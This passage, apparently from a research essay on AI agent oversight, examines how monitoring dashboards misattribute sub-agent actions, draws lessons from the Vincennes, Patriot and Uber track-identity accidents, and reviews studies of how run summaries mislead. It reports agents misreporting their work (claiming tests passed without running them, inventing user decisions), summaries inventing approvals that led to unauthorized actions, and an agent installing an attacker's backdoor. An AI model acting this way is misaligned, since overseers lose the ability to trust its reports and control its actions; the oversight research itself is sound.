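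The link between a sub-agent and the agent that started it can be easy to lose. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a format for session logs that requires the session's own identifier but makes the parent session's and the agent's identifiers optional, so a log can follow the format without showing who started the agent. Pearce, in *Inside the subagent trace file*, a blog post about Claude Code's files, notes that one field identifies the exact call that started a sub-agent. The field is spelled "toolUseId" in the file that describes the sub-agent but "toolUseID" in the lines of the session log. A program that checks for only one spelling could miss the connection even though both files contain it.

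**Sub-agents under one name.** Developers often name sub-agents by role, so a run may have several called "researcher". A dashboard that groups events by name merges them. For example, if a run has two researchers, and one makes ten connections to outside computers while the other makes none, the dashboard shows an average of five per agent, which describes neither.

A search for an agent's activity can also miss sessions in which it worked under another agent. According to OpenAI's documentation, filtering sessions by an agent's identifier matches only the session's root agent, the one at the top. An overseer who doesn't know this could take an empty result as proof that the agent did nothing.

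A dashboard shows one agent's work as two runs if the agent gets a new session identifier partway through. This can happen when a long-running agent crashes and restarts, or during context compaction, when software replaces the agent's long working history with a shorter summary so that it can continue. An alert set to trigger after five failed logins may then start counting again from zero, and an action in the second run may look unprompted because the instruction behind it is in the first. Uber's test car had a comparable fault before its fatal 2018 crash, when it lost a pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her.

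Even without errors, a session is often only part of a task. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents at work on GitHub, contains 363,624 tasks and 635,886 sessions, or about 1.75 sessions per task. Each session runs separately in a fresh, isolated environment, so the split is deliberate, and the dataset records which sessions belong to the same task. A dashboard that counted each session as a task would still overcount tasks by about 75%.

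### Where software has to guess

The radar analogy is weakest when software carries exact identifiers. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that writes the agent's identifier and a step number on every agent step. When one agent messages another, the tool can put the trace's identifier in the message, and the receiving side can restore it. The tool's records can then be joined by looking up matching values, without gates or odds, and two agents can work on the same file in the same second without risk of a mix-up.

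Matching events to agents becomes guesswork again when identifiers are missing, reused or lost at a boundary between systems. Wang and colleagues note that some logging systems focus on individual operations, while others also record interactions across such boundaries. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write a separate log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. The paper notes that passing the trace's identifier along with messages between agents would make it possible to follow the request directly.

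Matching events across the boundary between an agent's software and the operating system is harder, because the agent's log records a command, the operating system records a process, and often no identifier connects them. The time window that AgentSight uses to match actions to model responses, described earlier, is in effect a gate that rules out actions outside the window.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a more cautious matcher. For each command in the agent's log, it looks for processes that started within a window of at most three seconds after the command and that match its program name or arguments. If it finds exactly one, it links the process to the command and marks the link as inferred. If it finds several, it makes no link, because a wrong link could attribute one agent's action to another. In tests with artificial event streams, a version that always chose the nearest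 candidate made false links in cases where the cautious matcher made no link.

The cautious rule still fails when the monitor never recorded the true process and another process happens to match. The matcher then finds exactly one candidate and accepts it. Radar has the same problem when a sweep misses an object and the only echo in the gate comes from a neighboring object.

A monitor that only takes periodic snapshots can easily miss the process responsible for an event. Wong and Chen tested theirs on short-lived programs, with 30 trials at each setting. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, the monitor detected a program lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it never detected that program, and it detected one lasting about 260 milliseconds in 13 of 30 trials. Many of an agent's commands finish that quickly. More frequent snapshots would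 help, but observation already slowed tasks, which took 62% longer at the median even with the longest workload.

Another approach is to create the missing identifier. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses code in the operating system's kernel to label each exchange between an agent and its model, then copy the label to the processes, files and network connections that the agent's actions touch. In one of two case studies, an agent installed a script that opened a connection for an attacker when the system's scheduler later ran it. The scheduler was not a descendant of the agent, and the delay was far longer than AgentSight's window, so matching by process history or time would have failed. The label on the script identified the exchange that produced it.

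Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a file that many programs read, those programs might all pick up the agent's label. Bao and colleagues limit this with rules for when a label may be passed on, but they acknowledge they have not measured how often their links are false or missing.

Sometimes events can only be matched to agents by guesswork. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyzes more than 14 million search requests from AI agents, which had to be sorted into sessions after the fact. The method compares each new request with the active sessions from the same network address and adds it to the one whose topic it continues best. If no session scores above a threshold, the method starts a new one, and a gap of more than ten minutes always ends a session. This produced 3.97 million sessions, which looked generally coherent in manual spot checks. But coherence is weak evidence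 that a session came from a single agent, because two agents researching the same subject from one address would also look coherent if merged into one session.

Guessing which agent produced an event may be harder in some respects than guessing which aircraft produced a radar blip. An aircraft can't turn around instantly, so its last position and speed are a good guide to where it will be next. An agent can go from reading a spreadsheet to sending a message with no transition. Standard trackers also assume that an object produces at most one detection per sweep, whereas one agent command can open dozens of connections. But agent records contain text, filenames and addresses, which often identify their source far better than a blip does.

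An exact identifier in a log carries no measure of uncertainty, unlike a tracker's estimate, whose uncertainty (the S in the gate formula) can be shown on a display. If a bug writes agent A's identifier on agent B's records, every lookup still succeeds, and the display shows B's actions as A's with no sign of a mistake.

### How often this happens

Nobody seems to have published a rate of identity errors in real agent traces, so it is unclear whether a typical dashboard credits one event in a hundred to the wrong agent or one in a million. Wong and Chen tested their matcher's links on artificial events and checked the whole system on one real run. That run showed that the parts worked together, but it was too small to give an error rate.

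Some published figures measure how well automated methods assign blame for a failure, not how well events are attached to the right agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites results in which such methods picked the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time, though a later method raised the second figure to 36.2%. Assigning blame is difficult even when every record names the right agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that finding the agent that caused an outcome can fail because the record is fragmented, because the decisive step is hard to spot in a complete record, or because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Only fragmented records are a problem of data association, and better identifiers would do little about harm with no single cause.

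Researchers could probably measure attribution errors directly by running agents in a system that writes exact identifiers, hiding those identifiers from the program that joins the records, and checking the program's output against them. A trajectory metric would count broken, merged and swapped histories, which would not show up in a tally of correctly displayed events.

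## Three accidents involving wrong or lost tracks

Identity errors like these have contributed to deaths outside AI, and investigators have published detailed accounts of how. In each of the three accidents below, sensors detected a real aircraft or person, but people or software then misidentified it or misjudged what it was doing.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military shared with civilian airlines. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack. The main official account is the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), from an inquiry led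 by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its radar data on tape. The tapes show a steady climb inside the assigned airway, at no more than 385 knots. Crew members in the ship's control room remembered different altitudes:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitudes crew members remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
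| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 and 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |

Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, counts five people at separate consoles who described the airliner as descending. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also tracked it and saw it climbing. Two of them recognized it as a commercial flight, and one remembered that they had told their officer, who did not recall hearing it.

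The F-14 label probably came from a radio identification code. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with such a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout, but an operator on the Vincennes briefly saw a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it to the room.

Fogarty concluded that the reply came from another aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner's symbol as the airliner left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the zone from which the IFF device accepted replies stayed near the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. The device would then have shown the military aircraft's code as the airliner's. Nobody has confirmed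 which aircraft replied.

The large shared screens did little to help the crew correct the mistake. An operator labeled the track "F-14". The screens could not show altitude, and one of them drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The captain, Will Rogers, found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the center, although it was well inside the airway. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the "F-14" label remained on the track.

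### Two explanations for the reported descent

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked Navy medical officers for advice. In his report, he suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The tactical information coordinator, who kept calling out the altitude, was already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator unconsciously made the evidence fit that belief, a process he called "scenario fulfillment".

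The report also offers simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the shrinking distance, which listeners took for altitude, or may have mixed up the two numbers on the console. One operator remembered 7,800 feet, an altitude the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Several others remembered about the same figure, so they too may have been recalling an altitude from after the hit. That can't explain the reports of a descent that Rogers heard before he fired.

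Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues instead that the crew saw accurate data about a different aircraft. Ships in the area shared tracks over a radio data link, and each ship numbered new tracks from its own block of numbers. Dotterway reconstructs this sequence, largely from interviews with Rogers:

1. The Vincennes detects the airliner and gives its track the number 4474.
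2. The Sides detects it too and reports it as 4131.
3. Aegis recognizes that both tracks are the same object, keeps 4131 and frees 4474 for reuse. No alert tells the operators.
4. A destroyer in the Gulf of Oman gives 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane, which is descending and speeding up.
5. A British ship joins the link and passes the A-6's track to the Vincennes.
6. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asks what 4474 is doing. An operator types the number on a keypad, instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and gets the A-6's altitude and speed.

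The official timeline supports part of this. It confirms the change from 4474 to 4131 and records that an operator later called up 4474 for five seconds, when the system was tracking it 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, much closer to that track's speed than to the airliner's. The only data-link mix-up Fogarty ruled out was two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but in Dotterway's account they shared 4474.

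Other parts are much weaker. The claim that the A-6 was descending comes from Rogers, who gave the order to fire and had an obvious interest in the answer. The published timeline, which has many deletions, shows only one console calling up 4474, but Dotterway thinks eight crew members probably saw the A-6's data. Most of them also remembered the aircraft as 6 to 15 miles away, although the readout for 4474 should have put it more than 100 miles away.

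Dotterway's statistics don't add much. She plotted 18 remembered altitudes against time and found a weak downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49. She then removed the memories that were close to the tapes, along with two that seemed out of place, and the correlation strengthened to −0.84. But the tapes show a climb, so removing the memories that matched them would be expected to leave memories that don't show one.

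The main objection to the stress explanation is the number of witnesses. In his memoir, Rogers quotes a draft in which the Navy's medical team called it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misread their displays in the same way. This argument is strong only if they read their displays independently. The coordinator was repeating the reports on a shared voice circuit at every opening, and was reportedly yelling by the end. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted when he endorsed the report that it was unclear whether the others had reached their conclusion independently.

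Neither explanation is well established. The number 4474 was probably reused, and this could have caused one or two false reports, but it doesn't seem to explain all of the testimony.

Senior officers also disagreed about whether the false descent mattered. Crowe thought a correct altitude would probably not have settled the issue, since the aircraft could still have attacked from 13,000 feet and had not answered warnings, and very little time remained. Roberts attributes this view to Fogarty, but it comes from Crowe's endorsement. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in the combat system. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

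### Why reconstruction did not settle the matter

Roberts, who was Dotterway's thesis adviser, asks why investigators who started with much the same facts reached such different conclusions. She does not try to decide which explanation is right.

One reason is that the government needed answers quickly. The earliest reports described the airliner as outside its airway and descending, and later corrections made people suspect a cover-up. Fogarty's team of seven officers had less than four weeks to combine radar tapes analyzed in Virginia with interviews conducted in the Gulf. Rogers says the team received a briefing on the track numbers, but Roberts found no evidence that the final report included this information. The investigators organized their evidence as a timeline, and Roberts points out that a timeline shows the order of events but not which events caused others.

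Roberts also describes how a guess came to be treated as a finding. Fogarty wrote that stress "may have played a major role". In October 1988, five psychologists who had read the report told Congress that failures of judgment under stress had clearly contributed. Congress then funded a research program on decisions under stress. Its studies cited the Vincennes as an example of the problem, but neither the testimony nor the studies added evidence about what the crew had seen.

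Investigators lacked some of the evidence that could have settled the matter. The ship did not record the crew's internal voice circuits. The tapes recorded what many operators had selected at their consoles, but investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not determine what Rogers and two of his senior officers had done at theirs.

The clearest failure in this case was a data association error, in which the IFF device attached one aircraft's reply to another's track. The second use of 4474 shows the danger of reusing identifiers, whether or not it misled anyone that day. Both problems could occur in agent monitoring. For example, an overseer might select a new sub-agent while a side panel still shows the previous one's network traffic.

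The conditions on the ship are less similar to those of agent oversight. Rogers had under four minutes to deal with the aircraft, in the middle of a gun battle, and relied on what others told him. Most overseers of agents can open the underlying record themselves and can often pause an agent while they check. Pausing an agent unnecessarily does far less harm than firing a missile by mistake.

### Patriot, 2003

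Patriot is a ground-based air defense system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

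According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its Tornado inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defense. The inquiry criticized the classification rules as too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat expected from Iraq.

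The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), from a panel that advises the Pentagon, identifies three shortfalls:

- The military IFF system performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and nobody had fixed it.
- The different air defense systems did not reliably share tracks or work out which of their tracks were the same object. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own headquarters.
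- Patriot's software, displays and procedures did not suit the conditions. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it, which makes sense under heavy missile attack.

No heavy missile attack came. Over 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board describes as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the field had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

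The same record can therefore look excellent or terrible, depending on whether friendly shootdowns are compared with sorties or with targets engaged. Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But Hawley reports that US units engaged only 11 targets, so two friendly aircraft made up 18% of them.

Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made years earlier. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it. Crews practiced fixed routines in a culture that emphasized "trusting the system without question", so they had little reason to doubt a missile symbol.

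The public evidence does not show exactly why the software misclassified these two aircraft. The Board warns that there is "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", and its full report is classified. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, proposed in 2004 that Patriot radars covering the same area of sky had interfered with one another and created ghost targets, which the software took for missiles. Postol called this "an informed guess", and it remains a hypothesis. The Board's public summary does not mention it.

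The two explanations require different repairs. In the official account, the radar tracked a real object and the software misclassified it, so better classification rules would help. If Postol is right, at least some of the missiles were false tracks, and better classification rules would not fix that problem.

The case involved, at a minimum, misclassification combined with a very low rate of real threats. The same arithmetic applies to agents. A monitor that checks a million harmless runs and wrongly flags one in 20,000 raises 50 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real cases. But radar interference has no close counterpart in agent logs, and an agent's identity does not depend on a transponder answering in time. Few agent monitors need to act within seconds, so there is also less reason to leave the decision to software.

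A missing identification can mislead people in any system, though. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and narrowly missed a second one. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators had just come on shift and did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the accident entirely avoidable. An unknown contact could mean that an aircraft had failed to identify itself or that the ship's own equipment was faulty. An agent dashboard creates the same ambiguity if it leaves the "approved by" field blank both when nobody approved an action and when the approval service is down.

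### Uber's test car, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The car had kept detailed logs, so the NTSB could establish what the software had computed from moment to moment:

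| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
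| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors followed Herzberg for more than five seconds, and her successive positions would have shown a person steadily crossing the road. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using the positions recorded under the old one. With no history, it treated her as stationary. If the new classification lasted long enough, it began to predict movement again, until the next change erased the history.

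The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that this path would not work, but Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the car began to slow. The operator took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

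Few people dispute this sequence, but more disagree about how to divide the blame. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because a cell phone distracted them. In a statement to investigators, the operator had reported looking at the car's own monitoring screen. The NTSB also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. It did not name the lost tracking history as the probable cause, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. Uber later changed the software so that it kept using an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it.

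In this case, the track itself was broken. One part of the software gave another misleading input, so the prediction was wrong before anyone could have looked at it. The error did not come from a person misreading a display, as it did on the Vincennes.

An agent monitor could make the same mistake if it sorted an agent's work into activities and judged each one separately. In a hypothetical case, an agent reads a file of passwords, which the monitor labels "setup". The agent then compresses the file ("maintenance") and uploads it to an outside server ("reporting"). If every new label starts a new history, the monitor records three routine steps and misses the theft. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens.

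One difference is that the car had only seconds to use the history. When an agent monitor drops the history, the original records usually remain in storage, so someone can still join them and find the theft later, though perhaps not in time to stop the upload.

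## Summaries of agent runs

Records can be accurate and filed under the right agent and still give a false picture once software condenses them. Many dashboards show a few sentences about what the agent did, and a busy overseer may read nothing else. Those sentences can come from four different kinds of text:

| Text | Who writes it | What the writer works from | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
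| Closing report | The agent, in its last message to the user | Its own working history, or whatever is left of it | Reports success without having checked |
| Handoff summary | The agent, at context compaction | The history it is about to lose | Keeps an approval but drops its withdrawal |
| Trace summary | A second model, usually after the run | The recorded trace, often shortened | Adds a cause that links two events |
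| Reasoning summary or reconstruction | A model run by the AI provider or the monitoring tool | The agent's hidden reasoning, or only its inputs and outputs | Gives a motive the agent never expressed |

The agent writes its own closing reports and handoff summaries, so an error in them becomes a monitoring artifact only when a dashboard presents them as a record of events. Any error in a trace summary or an account of the agent's reasoning is a monitoring artifact, because monitoring tools produce these.

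### A false summary of the payroll run

Suppose that in the invented payroll run, sub-agent A wrote a plan that included comparing its totals with last month's, and then never made the comparison. A summarizing model might produce this:

> Sub-agent A totaled the payroll and checked the totals against last month's. Sub-agent B posted a status note, noticed a mistake in it and posted a corrected version. B then deleted the files to prevent further confusion.

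| Part of the summary | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "checked the totals against last month's" | A planned this but didn't do it | A plan reported as an action |
| "noticed a mistake", "a corrected version" | Both attempts contained the same note | Invention |
| No mention of a timeout | The first attempt timed out and B's software retried | Omission |
| "the files" | B deleted only temporary files | A lost qualification |
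| "to prevent further confusion" | The orchestrator had told B to clean up | A cause supplied by the summarizer |

The summary names the right agents and puts their actions in a believable order. An overseer would conclude that A had checked its work and that B had published a mistake and then removed the evidence.

Good writing is a poor guide to whether a summary of an agent run is accurate. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared several ways of getting models to summarize ordinary documents, not agent logs. The methods whose summaries most resembled the reference summaries tended to score lower on factual faithfulness, with a correlation of −0.685.

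### What agents leave out of their closing reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with their plans and logs. It used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings from developers who used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

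They sorted actions into six types, such as reading, writing and executing. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the planned steps from what the agent wrote during the run and the claims from its final message. A program matched each claim to at most one action in the log using filenames and commands, and used the model when that failed.

On average, 90.6% of a session's actions matched no claim in the report. In a second test, the model saw only the report and estimated how many actions of each type the log contained. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 means no overlap with the log.

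The first figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even "I updated the three configuration files" counts as covering one. A report with four claims can therefore cover at most 7% of a 59-action log.

The amount that reports left out hardly varied with the quality of the work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions. An overseer therefore can't treat a fuller report as a sign that the work went well.

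Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift toward the plan when the agent departs from it. Write P for the sequence of planned action types, L for the log and R for the report. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both of two lists in the same order, with gaps allowed, and the vertical bars give the length of a list. Their two measures are:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

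repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose agent A planned to read, write and then execute a comparison. It only read and wrote, but reported doing all three. Divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Divergence averaged 0.36 over the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, and agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. Reports did not generally favor the plan, since median repair was zero and repair was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report leans back toward the plan.

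Part of that correlation is built into the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, then anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, so its maximum rises with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three lists, but this doesn't remove the effect. Repeating the analysis with plans taken from other sessions would help show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas. Agents probably do sometimes report plans as actions, but the 0.55 correlation is weaker evidence of this than it looks.

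They also hoped to measure how many claims were false. The model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported, but it failed a check against hand coding. On a sample of 99 claims, it found support for 67%, while the human coder found support for 36%. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% except that the model was too lenient.

One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained only commands that inspected existing work. A third reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no push.

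### How often agents oversell their work

An unsupported claim can be anything from a reasonable guess to an invented test result. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for the serious cases in about 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organization where Zhang works.

An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. The agent need not intend to mislead, but it must have been able to give an accurate statement easily. *MCAIR* (2026) uses "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness" for a narrower failure, in which the agent doesn't complete the task but reports that it did.

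The LessWrong version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes the full instructions for the judge, Claude Opus 5. The judge collects the agent's claims and looks for evidence about each one in the transcript. It flags a claim if the evidence contradicts it, or if the agent reports a check it never made. It doesn't flag a claim if the agent disclosed the specific gap in the same message. A case is severe if the behavior was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. While developing the instructions, the team had a second model argue against each severe verdict, then reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

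The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions (a handful). The users, tasks and agents all differed, so the gap has no single obvious explanation, but it means the 1.8% rate shouldn't be applied to agents in general.

In one severe case, an agent asked its user 16 planning questions through a broken tool, and every answer came back empty. The agent still attributed specific decisions to the user and saved them in a file that later agents would treat as settled. A dashboard that displayed this file would falsely suggest that the agent had carefully consulted the user.

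The 1.8% and 35.3% figures come from the same collection but don't conflict. Zhang counted sessions with a severe case, while Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted every claim for which their model found no supporting action.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on developers' complaints instead. It identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent, drawn from 20,574 sessions, some of them also from SWE-chat. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. That share grew over time while episodes became rarer overall, but the growth wasn't statistically significant within either of the two kinds of coding tool studied. The method misses the most convincing false reports because it can detect only those that developers noticed.

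### Approvals and restrictions in handoff summaries

Agents often continue from a handoff summary that no person has read, and a dashboard can later show the same text as the history of the run.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested whether these summaries contain permissions or requirements that the record doesn't support. The agents worked on synthetic tasks such as merging customer records, publishing reports and changing code. For each task, a ledger listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval, giving Chu a ground truth independent of the models.

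In one set of new tasks, two small models with downloadable weights wrote 2,138 readable summaries. A rule-based program flagged sentences that seemed to conflict with the ledger. Two AI readers, separate copies of Claude Opus 5.5, then judged the flagged summaries, and Chu counted a case only if both confirmed it:

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Readable summaries | 1,044 | 1,094 |
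| Flagged for an unsupported restriction | 44 | 73 |
| Confirmed | 13 (1.2%) | 26 (2.4%) |
| Flagged for an unsupported authorization | 42 | 60 |
| Confirmed | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (1.3%) |

Flagging reduced the number of summaries to read from 2,138 to at most 219. But the percentages are shares of all 2,138, so every unflagged summary counts as clean. If the rules caught only half of the real cases, the true rates would be twice as high. Nobody knows how many cases the rules missed, so Chu treats the percentages as lower bounds.

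The rates are lower bounds only if the confirmed cases are real. The AI readers agreed closely with each other, but this is weak evidence that the cases are real because the readers are copies of one model. Chu and a second person read a sample from an earlier set and said yes more often than the AI readers did. This suggests the rates are not inflated, although Chu and the AI readers agreed on only 78% of 60 items.

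One of the false authorizations shows how omitting a qualification can affect what an agent does. An invented colleague approved renaming a folder at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The agent's summary included the approval but not the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it renamed the folder in two of those runs. It never renamed the folder when neutral filler replaced the sentence about the approval.

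Across two sets of such reruns, replacing false authorizations cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs. Chu pooled the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Agents that kept their full history took no unauthorized actions in the first two sets and four in the later one.

A false authorization is especially bad for an overseer because the error that leads to the unauthorized action also makes the action look legitimate. The dashboard would show an approval followed by the action it seemed to permit.

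Many of the unsupported restrictions came from misreading a rejection. In one run, an agent asked for permission to publish to a wrongly named target, and the system refused. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing needed approval, although publishing to the correct target needed none. Removing such sentences had less effect. Chu's preplanned test showed no significant change in how often agents asked for confirmation, and a follow-up showed only a fragile change.

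Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agent's instructions with one that explained where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, this reduced confirmed restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries and hardly changed requests for approvals that were required.

The results may not carry over to larger models or real work. However, Chu cites a report in which OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of the compaction summaries one model wrote during training and 0.27% of another's. OpenAI says better grading lowered the rate in later training runs.

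### Summaries by a second model

When a second model summarizes a trace, the summary depends on the model's instructions as well as on the records. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) describes a cautious summarizer, which is instructed to report observable actions without inferring whether they were correct or what unrecorded reasoning lay behind them. It receives the task, the agent's actions and final code change, and the benchmark's correct solution. The correct solution is meant to help it identify the relevant files, but could also lead it to describe what the agent should have done.

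*GenMem* (2026) instructs the summarizer not to invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence, and to mark a run as low in evidence if it contains only a final answer. But the summarizer must also explain the "likely divergence" in a failed run. This practically requires it to name a cause, although a trace often records only a sequence of events.

Such instructions probably help, but models don't always follow them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this incidentally. They asked their model only for actions that the agent said it intended to take, but 33 of the 171 steps in their hand-checked sample were not in the agent's text. Some of these came from plans that the agent was describing, not proposing.

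Models also have trouble identifying the causes of errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, gave 13 models 693 agent runs, 443 of which had ended in a plausible but wrong answer, and asked which step was responsible. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right step 41.1% of the time. Five commercial models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors. Human annotators initially agreed on the step about 78% of the time.

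The test was deliberately hard, since it left out runs on which four models had all agreed, and the leading models tested date from 2025. Current models would probably do better on ordinary runs. But when a summary contains the word "because", an overseer can't tell whether the cause was in the record or the summarizer guessed it.

A summarizer should have the option to leave the cause of an inaccurate self-report undetermined. Tang and colleagues gave their summarizer a "cannot determine" option, which it used for 48% of the inaccurate self-reports.

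### Summaries and reconstructions of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but providers don't always release it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that return the raw text. OpenAI returns only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), while Google shows the full text in its web console but not through its API. *Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic returns raw reasoning by default to callers who request it. Other published accounts disagree, perhaps because what Anthropic returns depends on the model and the settings.

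Provider-written summaries can leave out much of a model's reasoning. For a small set of competition mathematics problems, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries of a Claude model's reasoning were about a fifth as long as the reasoning itself, and that one summary contained only remarks on formatting the answer. An overseer who mistook such a summary for the full reasoning would think the model had hardly considered the problem.

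Even the full text of an agent's reasoning may not explain its decision. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that written reasoning doesn't always represent the computation that produced the answer. A summary of that reasoning is one step further removed from the computation.

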